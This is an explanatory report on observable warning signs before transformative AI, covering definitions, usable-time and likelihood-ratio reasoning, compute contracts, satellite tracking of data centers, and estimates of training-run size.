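# Warning signs before transformative AI: compute purchases, training runs and near-transformative systems

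## What a warning sign is and how to measure the time it gives

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who study AI disagree about when it will arrive, and some doubt that it ever will. A warning sign is something others could observe before TAI arrives that suggests it is coming. Possible signs include contracts for computer chips, the size of the computations that produce new AI models, or a model that already does a good part of what TAI would do. A sign's usefulness depends on how reliably it points to TAI and how much time it leaves to act.

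Suppose that TAI were two years away. An outsider with no access to any AI company's internal systems could see the spending today. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), added up the deals in that filing and got roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, on terms that run as late as 2036. The outsider could also read a few independent assessments. Daily Maverick, in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), reported two from November 2026. METR, a research organisation that examined internal evidence at Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, put the probability of systems able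 to automate virtually all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The group's models may well be wrong, but two years is no longer a far-fetched assumption. The outsider would mostly miss the most telling evidence, the systems that companies have built and not released.

Whether two years would be enough depends on what they are needed for. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, says that TAI a century away leaves ample time for research, while TAI two years away may call for immediate and drastic action worldwide. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that better unemployment insurance and larger retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. They concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the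 preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

### What counts as transformative

The comparison with past revolutions comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Because the comparison leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI passes if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a change of that size. The second is that it could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people. The third is that it could itself be the technology that drives the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

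Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this is. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like common talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death and the two world wars, and larger than the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

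"Transformative" is also used more loosely. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four earlier definitions, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would have effects like those of electricity. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which is the level Karnofsky means. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, now claims that its product belongs at this top level, though it has an incentive to say so because it is selling shares. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), the company's prospectus presents AI as a force that will change the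 economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity or the internet did.

TAI is defined by its effect on the world, while two related terms are defined by what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Sarma and colleagues use the term, means systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Superintelligence, as Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An AI that could form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as the industrial revolution did would be TAI, even if it could not do most other kinds of work and so was not AGI. An AGI that never left the laboratory would change very little, so it would not be TAI.

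These distinctions change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Forecasts from late 2026 are far shorter, but they are still for different milestones. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a review of that November's forecast revisions, that people are talking about different things. For instance, the AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for AI that outperforms the leading human AI researchers, which would matter a great deal but is not yet TAI.

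The length of notice also depends on what counts as "arrival". A system first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Customers and firms then adopt it, and later productivity, employment or the balance of power between states measurably shifts. The delays between these stages vary. In American manufacturing, the gains from electricity came two to four decades after its adoption, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. It is safer to measure notice up to the date when systems capable of driving the transformation first exist, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even if nobody sells it. A labor ministry could reasonably count to the later date when jobs begin to disappear, which would give it more time.

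### A measurable stand-in for "near-transformative"

A near-transformative system is clearly short of TAI but close enough to show that TAI may follow soon. This definition is clear, but it hardly helps an observer recognize such a system, because whether a system is "close enough" is what the observer is trying to find out. The observer needs a threshold that a system either has or has not reached.

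*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the most developed candidate, which is the starting point for its model of how fast AI becomes transformative. That starting point is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's work includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and workflow, and could do so within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that the AI can do the tasks and that there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the people now doing them.

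Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary but has reasons for picking a figure near it. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, which would be little evidence about AI in general. At 50%, the effects might already be close to transformative, in which case the warning would come with the event. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that pays for human labor, so the 20% mark corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year.

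The 20% mark is hard to measure. Nobody has a list of the world's cognitive tasks with prices attached, and the list changes as new tasks appear. Growth in output is easier to observe, but Davidson notes that bottlenecks could hold output back even while capabilities grow explosively. Revenue can also lag behind capabilities. By Davidson's arithmetic, automating even 1% of cognitive tasks should add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year, less than a tenth of that. Customers may gain much more than they pay, and other companies sell AI too. The larger problem is that the 20% mark concerns what AI *could* readily do, so a model might pass it while output and revenue still looked like those of a far weaker technology.

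### The vocabulary of compute

Most of the early signs concern compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power that companies use to develop and run AI. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.7. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second for a chip with the same peak as Nvidia's H100. A person doing one operation a second would need about 31 million years to do what that chip can do in one second. Because companies own many kinds of chip, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI has put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million of these.

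A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its size in FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the fraction of that peak they achieve, and the seconds they run. A firm that rents 1,000 such chips for 30 days and achieves 30% of peak can do a modest run of about 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $1.4 million.

Before that run, developers carry out trial experiments, which use most of the compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final runs behind released models. Inference is running the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot to shorten an email. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27%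 of that went to serving customers. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool shared among all these uses, so an outsider who counts its chips still can't tell what they are being used for.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software, a gain of one order of magnitude. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of dollars spent, FLOP per dollar, and software efficiency. Contracts and chip specifications help in estimating the first two, but a company can improve its software without buying anything, so tracking purchases can miss growth in effective compute.

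### Usable time

Lead time is the interval from the first observable sign to the arrival of TAI. Much of it may be gone before anyone can use it. Detection delay is the time until people able to act have seen the sign and believe it, and response time is how long a given response takes from decision to effect. What remains is usable time:

**Usable time = lead time − detection delay − response time**

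In an invented example, a sign appears 30 months before TAI. Officials need 8 months to notice and accept it, and the measure they choose takes 18 months to work. That leaves 30 − 8 − 18 = 4 months that they could hesitate and still be in time. If the measure took 30 months, the result would be −8, and the sign would come too late. Whether a sign gives enough time therefore depends on the response. Cutting a month from the detection delay also adds as much time as a sign that appears a month earlier, and may be easier to achieve.

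Detection delay includes both the time before evidence becomes available and the time people then take to believe it. Reuters, in a report carried by The Korea Times, published Anthropic's 2025 revenue and operating loss for the first time in late September 2026, almost nine months after the year had ended. Mowshowitz complains that many forecasters revised their views only after METR's visit to Anthropic, although the companies had been describing their internal pace in public and the forecasters should have made much of the revision months earlier.

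Averages can mislead here. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lead time is equally likely to be 20 or 40 months. The average lead time is still 30 months and the average usable time is still 4 months, but in half the cases the response takes effect six months too late. The probability that usable time is positive is therefore more useful for planning than the average usable time.

### False alarms, missed alarms and the likelihood ratio

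A warning sign can fail by appearing when TAI does not follow within the period in question (a false alarm) or by not appearing before TAI arrives (a missed alarm). According to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, a missed alarm might happen if a sudden technical advance led straight to radical change, with no lesser effects beforehand to serve as warnings.

A more sensitive warning sign misses fewer real dangers but raises more false alarms. A government that treats every billion-dollar data center as an alarm will miss little but will constantly be wrong. One that waits for a model that automates a fifth of cognitive work will seldom be wrong but may act too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Sarma and colleagues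 acknowledge the case for treating lateness as the worse error, since dangerous systems without safeguards could do severe harm, but they also note that the costs of acting early are easy to overlook. Nobody can count the innovations that a premature rule discouraged or the start-ups that could not afford to comply with it.

How much should a sign change one's mind? That depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the sign is if TAI is near than if it is not. With "near" fixed as, say, within three years,

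**Likelihood ratio = P(sign | TAI is near) ÷ P(sign | TAI is not near)**

The ratio's numerator is one minus the rate of missed alarms, and its denominator is the rate of false alarms. Multiplying the odds before seeing the sign by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

In another invented example, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that TAI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4. A sign that would appear in 60% of the worlds where TAI is near and 10% of the others has a ratio of 6, so seeing it moves the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. A sign that is nearly always present, such as a new record for the largest training run, might appear 95% of the time if TAI is near and 90% of the time if not. Its ratio is about 1.06, so seeing it raises the probability only from 20% to 21%. Its absence would be more informative. If the records stopped, the ratio would be 5% to 10%, or one half, and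 the probability would drop to about 11%.

Sarma and colleagues rate several signals for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each signal is, and they rate compute trends "high". They state that the rating does not measure predictive accuracy for specific timelines, and they describe compute as necessary but not sufficient for capability. A sign can therefore be highly robust in their sense and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Forecasts can be uninformative too. An analysis of a limited set of past predictions found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the prediction, so a new forecast in that range is weak evidence of how close AGI is now.

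These probabilities are judgments, because TAI has never arrived and there is no track record to estimate them from, and careful people may disagree widely about them. An observer also can't simply multiply the ratios of several signs together. A chip contract and the training run that uses those chips are largely the same piece of evidence, and counting them as two independent warnings will make the observer too confident.

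## Compute purchases: what can be seen and how far ahead

A company that wants a large block of compute has to pay for chips, find a site with enough electricity, build or convert a data center, and install the machines. All of this happens before anyone can train or run a model there, so purchases are among the earliest signs that TAI might be coming. They are also hard to hide completely. For a new data center in the United States, the steps look roughly like this:

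| Step | What outsiders can learn | Where they can learn it | Months before first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing and chip orders | Price, start date, right to cancel | Announcements, prospectuses, suppliers' accounts | About 12 to 18 for large orders |
| Land and power | Location, generators, planned buildings | Permits, grid operators, turbine suppliers | 48 or more for some grid connections |
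| Construction | Progress and cooling capacity | Satellite images | About 4 to 24 |
| Chip installation | Total chips sold, rarely where they went | Chip makers' accounts | A few weeks to 3 months |
| First use | Whether the site is running, sometimes who uses it | Drone images, company statements | 0 |

The ranges overlap, and the fastest builders do several steps at once.

### Contracts and chip orders

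Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Two of its announced deals fit that range. In October 2025 it agreed to buy up to one million of Google's AI chips. *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that the deal was expected to add more than a gigawatt (GW) of computing power by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft under a contract whose term begins in November 2026, according to *Novi moćan AI savez* on the Croatian news site tportal. An official who learned of such an order on the day it was signed would have at least a year before the chips ran, and some months more before any model trained on them existed.

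Rentals of machines that are already running, or nearly ready, give much less notice. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns the AI developer xAI and its two Colossus data centers in Memphis. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic signed a contract in May 2026 to rent about 325,000 chips there and began receiving them the same month. Google's contract for another 110,000 became public on June 5, about four months before it starts in October (Bavto, 2026). In the first few weeks of the third quarter, SpaceX sold another $6.7 billion of computing, also to begin in October.

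Outsiders may not learn the size of a company's compute orders until long after it places them. On September 6, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found a little over $180 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's own announcements. Three weeks later, Reuters saw a confidential prospectus that listed at least $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). The public version of October 26 left the total blank. An updated prospectus then put it at $895.4 billion through 2045 (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*).

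The jumps overstate how much Anthropic had left undisclosed, because the totals cover different things and the company kept signing deals. Still, anyone relying on its announcements in early September would have been badly wrong about its commitments, and most of the correction came only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares. A developer that stayed private could disclose much less. The headline total of $895.4 billion is also a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic will have in two years, because part of the spending falls between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

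Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* looked for the missing purchases in the accounts of the companies that sell the compute, and found that the largest deals are the hardest to see. Google and Amazon are so big that their contracts with Anthropic are not visible within company-wide totals, while smaller suppliers have to name a customer as important to them as Anthropic is.

### Land, power and construction

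A request for grid power used to be the earliest sign of a compute purchase. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, reports that the wait for a grid connection has grown from 12–18 months in 2022 to at least four years, and that large transformers take two to four years to arrive. A company that waits for a grid connection therefore has to show its plans to a utility years ahead.

Builders in a hurry bring their own generators, which also leave traces. In the United States, gas turbines and backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and someone has to supply them. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, could see xAI's power plans in the order book of Solaris, a turbine supplier. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. The warning was shorter than that date implied, because by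 July 2026 the power plant serving Colossus 2 already had turbines for more than 1.2 GW.

Once construction starts, satellites can follow it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers do this. Free, low-resolution images show them when a builder clears the land and puts on the roofs. In sharper commercial images they look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They then count the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat:

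**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which by standard conversions comes to about 212 MW. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

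Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, so a finished roof gives about five months' notice. Land clearing gives earlier notice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power, including cooling.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below about 100 MW are easy to miss. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment to look for in satellite images, and many places outside the United States publish no permits. Developers may also be moving toward smaller sites, which are harder to spot. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic first looked for large sites, then considered ones of 200 MW, and is now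 open to data centers as small as 50 MW because it can get them sooner.

Chips are harder to follow than the buildings. Their makers often do not disclose exact sales, so estimates rest on financial reports and analysts' guesses, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* points out. Chips also take time to go into use after they are sold. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if the usual delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. A lack of electricity delays some chips much longer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has complained of having chips in stock that the company cannot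 plug in.

### The scale of the buildout

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years in terms of electrical power. Its data centers had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023. That rose to 0.6 GW a year later and reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 0.8 GW on average. OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its power because newer chips do more with each watt. Power tripled each year, while computing capacity roughly quadrupled, growing about 17-fold over the two years.

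For the other developers outsiders must rely on estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
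| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are so wide that nobody outside can say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. They are widest for the laboratories inside Google and Meta, because neither company reveals how it divides its chips between AI research and its other businesses. Google DeepMind could double its compute without any outsider being sure of it.

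These figures are also a year old. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and The Indian Express's sources expect Anthropic to have more than 3.5 GW this year and to aim for twice that in 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Worldwide growth is slower. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

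Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. The largest upcoming site is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Outsiders can therefore identify the likely record holders about two years ahead, provided that nobody builds much faster than usual.

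Much less is visible in China. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW site using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. If the report is right, this is about as much power as the largest American sites have, but not necessarily as much compute, which also depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

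### Faster building, shorter notice

SpaceX's prospectus gives about two years as the industry benchmark for building a 100 MW data center on empty land. It claims that the company brought the first cluster of chips at Colossus 1 online in 122 days, by converting an old factory, and the first at Colossus 2 in 91 days. The Colossus 2 cluster was the larger of the two, with about 210 MW of computing power according to the prospectus.

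These numbers depend heavily on the date one counts from. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a dated record of the site, shows land clearing starting on February 28, 2025, and the first cluster running by October 19, almost eight months later. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, count six months for 200 MW. They also say SpaceX built Colossus 1's 300 MW in 122 days. The 300 MW seems to be the size of the completed site, because Epoch AI finds only 35 MW running after 109 days. Three weeks later the site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a third of what it has now.

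The eight-month figure is the useful one for outside observers, because their notice begins when the bulldozers arrive. Eight months is still short compared with the roughly 15 months that Bisnow, a property news service, cites for similar sites by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI in *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Later expansion can be even faster. Colossus 2 nearly doubled in ten weeks, from 490 MW on April 6, 2026 to 946 MW on June 15.

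Even specialists with good images find such dates hard to predict. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026. According to Epoch's later records, the site had about 690 MW in early April, counting the usual 40% added for cooling and other equipment, and passed 1 GW sometime before mid-June. The date Epoch forecast three months ahead was therefore two to four months too early. An error of that size is small for an investor but would matter to an official with only four months of usable time.

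SpaceX is an extreme case, but other companies are also building data centers faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite images to follow 138 American projects due in 2025, and found that the median construction time had fallen by five months. Very large projects were no slower than small ones. Meta went furthest, putting chips in industrial tents while the concrete for the permanent buildings was still curing.

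The next test is SpaceX's plan for 2027. Musk has said that the company could build 10 GW that year, more than five times everything OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the figure is credible, though they concede that SpaceX must still search the country for land with easy permits and access to gas. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, SemiAnalysis has since identified sites with room for 9 GW. Doubts remain because land is only one constraint, and SpaceX has promised to phase out the extra turbines at its Mississippi power plant by July 2027. But SpaceX now starts building before it has decided how to power a site, so the electricity supply no longer gives advance notice of construction. It also sells large blocks of compute three to five months before delivery, so a developer that can buy on those terms need not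 reveal its plans 12 to 18 months ahead.

Announcements produce many false alarms. SynMax counted nearly 600 American projects, totaling more than 30 GW, that were supposed to open in 2026, but by April it expected only about 200 projects and 10 GW to open that year. Plans can also change after construction starts. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, as Epoch AI notes in its review of the Stargate sites. An observer who counts only sites with cooling equipment in place will make fewer such mistakes but will have perhaps a year less notice.

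### Why most purchases are weak evidence

Even if an outsider could see every compute purchase on the day it was made, most purchases would provide little evidence about transformative AI, because the same chips can be used to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference for around a billion users; in 2024, R&D had a larger share. A contract for 1 GW does not specify this split, and the buyer can change it later.

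Customer demand alone may justify very large compute orders. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company could not meet all the demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year from 1 GW of recent Nvidia chips, which would cost about $12 billion a year to rent at ordinary prices. Their estimate may be too high, and they sell data to investors in this industry. But even if the revenue were half what they estimate, a developer that did not expect TAI would still buy as much compute as it could find.

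Purchases also depend on what investors and suppliers will finance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says that the largest developers are planning projects that cost far more than their profits. The money has to come from people who expect large returns, and few of them have seen an unreleased model. Broadcom, the supplier for one $63 billion purchase of chips that Anthropic will lease, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion. Broadcom profits from the sale, so its willingness to bear the risk reveals little about what Anthropic's researchers have found. Anthropic itself doesn't know how much compute it will need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes are hard to avoid.

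A record order therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, much like a record training run. An outsider would learn more from a broad collapse in orders, though a fall in the stock market might also cause one.

Purchases can also fail to give warning, since a developer might acquire far more compute without anyone buying a chip. Epoch AI's median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five leading developers at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the world's working AI compute if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two, and Epoch AI judges that the share was probably under half. The rest ran recommendation systems and other companies' models, among other things. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold about 71% of the total, so a few decisions could redirect much of it. Google alone had around 4 million H100-equivalents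 running, of which Google DeepMind used 1.6 million. Google could have more than doubled its AI laboratory's compute by diverting capacity from its cloud customers and its advertising business.

xAI built Colossus 1 for its own Grok models, as Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* recounts, and in May 2026 rented all of it to Anthropic. Satellite images would not have shown the change. The site has about 276,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 23% of the compute Anthropic was using five months earlier.

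The room for such transfers may shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, expand a third faster than the total each year, and hold about 80% within five years. Little compute would then be left to redirect, so a developer that wanted much more would have to order new chips, and purchases would be a better sign than they are today.

### What a distinctive purchase would look like

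A more telling sign would be a developer moving compute from paying customers to research. That would mean giving up current revenue for research that might fail, so a company would be unlikely to do it on a large scale unless it expected a great deal from the research, perhaps because its models had begun to do much of it.

Anthropic's accounts already show something like this shift, but it has a more ordinary explanation. Serving customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Training, research and internal use, which includes staff's everyday use of Claude, rose from about half to about two thirds. But compute spending on customers still more than doubled, and revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic was earning much more from each unit of compute and could expand its research without cutting off customers.

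The warning sign is a fall in the absolute amount of compute used to serve customers while demand stays high. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 from customers for each dollar it spent serving them. The last customers served may bring in less than that average, but giving up a large part of this income would still be very expensive, and few ordinary business reasons would explain doing so.

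It would be similarly odd for a company to take back chips it rents out. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity it has promised, which should happen in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it could reallocate the capacity to its own projects. If it gave up that rent to train or run its own models, Anthropic would have to look for a replacement in a tight market, and the news would probably get out within weeks. Outsiders might then have close to three months before the chips changed hands. However, SpaceX might only be trying to catch up with its rivals.

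How much a developer pays for fast delivery could be informative too. SpaceX can charge $30 to $50 billion a year for 1 GW, several times the ordinary rate, because it delivers so quickly. A developer with customers waiting can pay this and still make a profit. If a developer paid it for research alone, that would show that a few months mattered enormously to it, whether because of a discovery or a competitor.

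All of these tests need information about how companies use their compute, which becomes public late, if at all. Anthropic's figures for January to June 2026 were released on October 26, so a shift at the start of the year would have taken almost ten months to appear, and then only as part of a six-month average. Customers might notice a shift sooner through higher prices or tighter limits on use, but high demand can also cause these changes. Anthropic restricted free use and raised some prices in 2025 because its coding tool had attracted too many customers.

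## Training runs: how large they are and why they have become harder to read

A developer can use its chips to serve customers, run experiments or train its next model. Outsiders have followed training most closely, because for years the largest runs grew steadily enough to extrapolate. The leading developers now rarely disclose the size of their runs, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Estimating a run from outside

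The usual calculation is the one from the first section, with "utilization" for the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve:

**Training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds**

Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. Each H100 has a peak of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses 100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the same utilization, a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents would do about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

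The formula can also be used to estimate utilization from a run's total compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, SemiAnalysis examined leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so at full speed those chips would have done nearly 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which implies a utilization of about 30%.

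Outsiders usually have to guess the utilization. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. For reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes, their article gives lower ranges, 5 to 20% in one place and 1 to 10% in another. Utilization is lower in RL because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them, and chips run less efficiently while it does. At 10%, the 100,000 H100s in the example would do about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of the first answer, so someone who knew the exact number of chips and dates could still be wrong by a factor of four.

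When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can better estimate the computation used to train it. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is also Epoch AI's figure.

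When neither the hardware nor the model's details are public, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. Its researchers fit a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute they know, then use it to estimate compute for the other model. When they tested the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times too high. They don't use the method for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, because those models' scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer.

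Epoch AI's *AI Models* database grades its estimates by confidence. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth in either direction, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. At the historical growth rate of about fivefold a year, those errors correspond to about 8, 17 and 25 months of growth. Someone relying on a speculative estimate could therefore misjudge a developer's position on the trend by two years, which is as long as the whole lead time in some scenarios.

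### A record that has hardly moved

Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. In Epoch's breakdown for models since 2018, cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, the number of chips grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of chips 1.4-fold. Multiplied together, these account for growth of only about 3.6-fold a year, perhaps partly because the two estimates cover different periods.

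The largest known run has fallen far behind this trend. In a summary from the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, which was the first model in its data above 10<sup>26</sup>. If the record had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4 onward, it would now be close to 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

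Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page lists ten short analyses from mid-September to mid-November 2026, on subjects such as chip sales, inference capacity and the use of AI in research papers, but none reports a training run larger than the existing record. That record is itself doubtful because estimates of xAI's largest run by late 2025 ranged from about 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>, according to Transformer, which considered the upper figure dubious.

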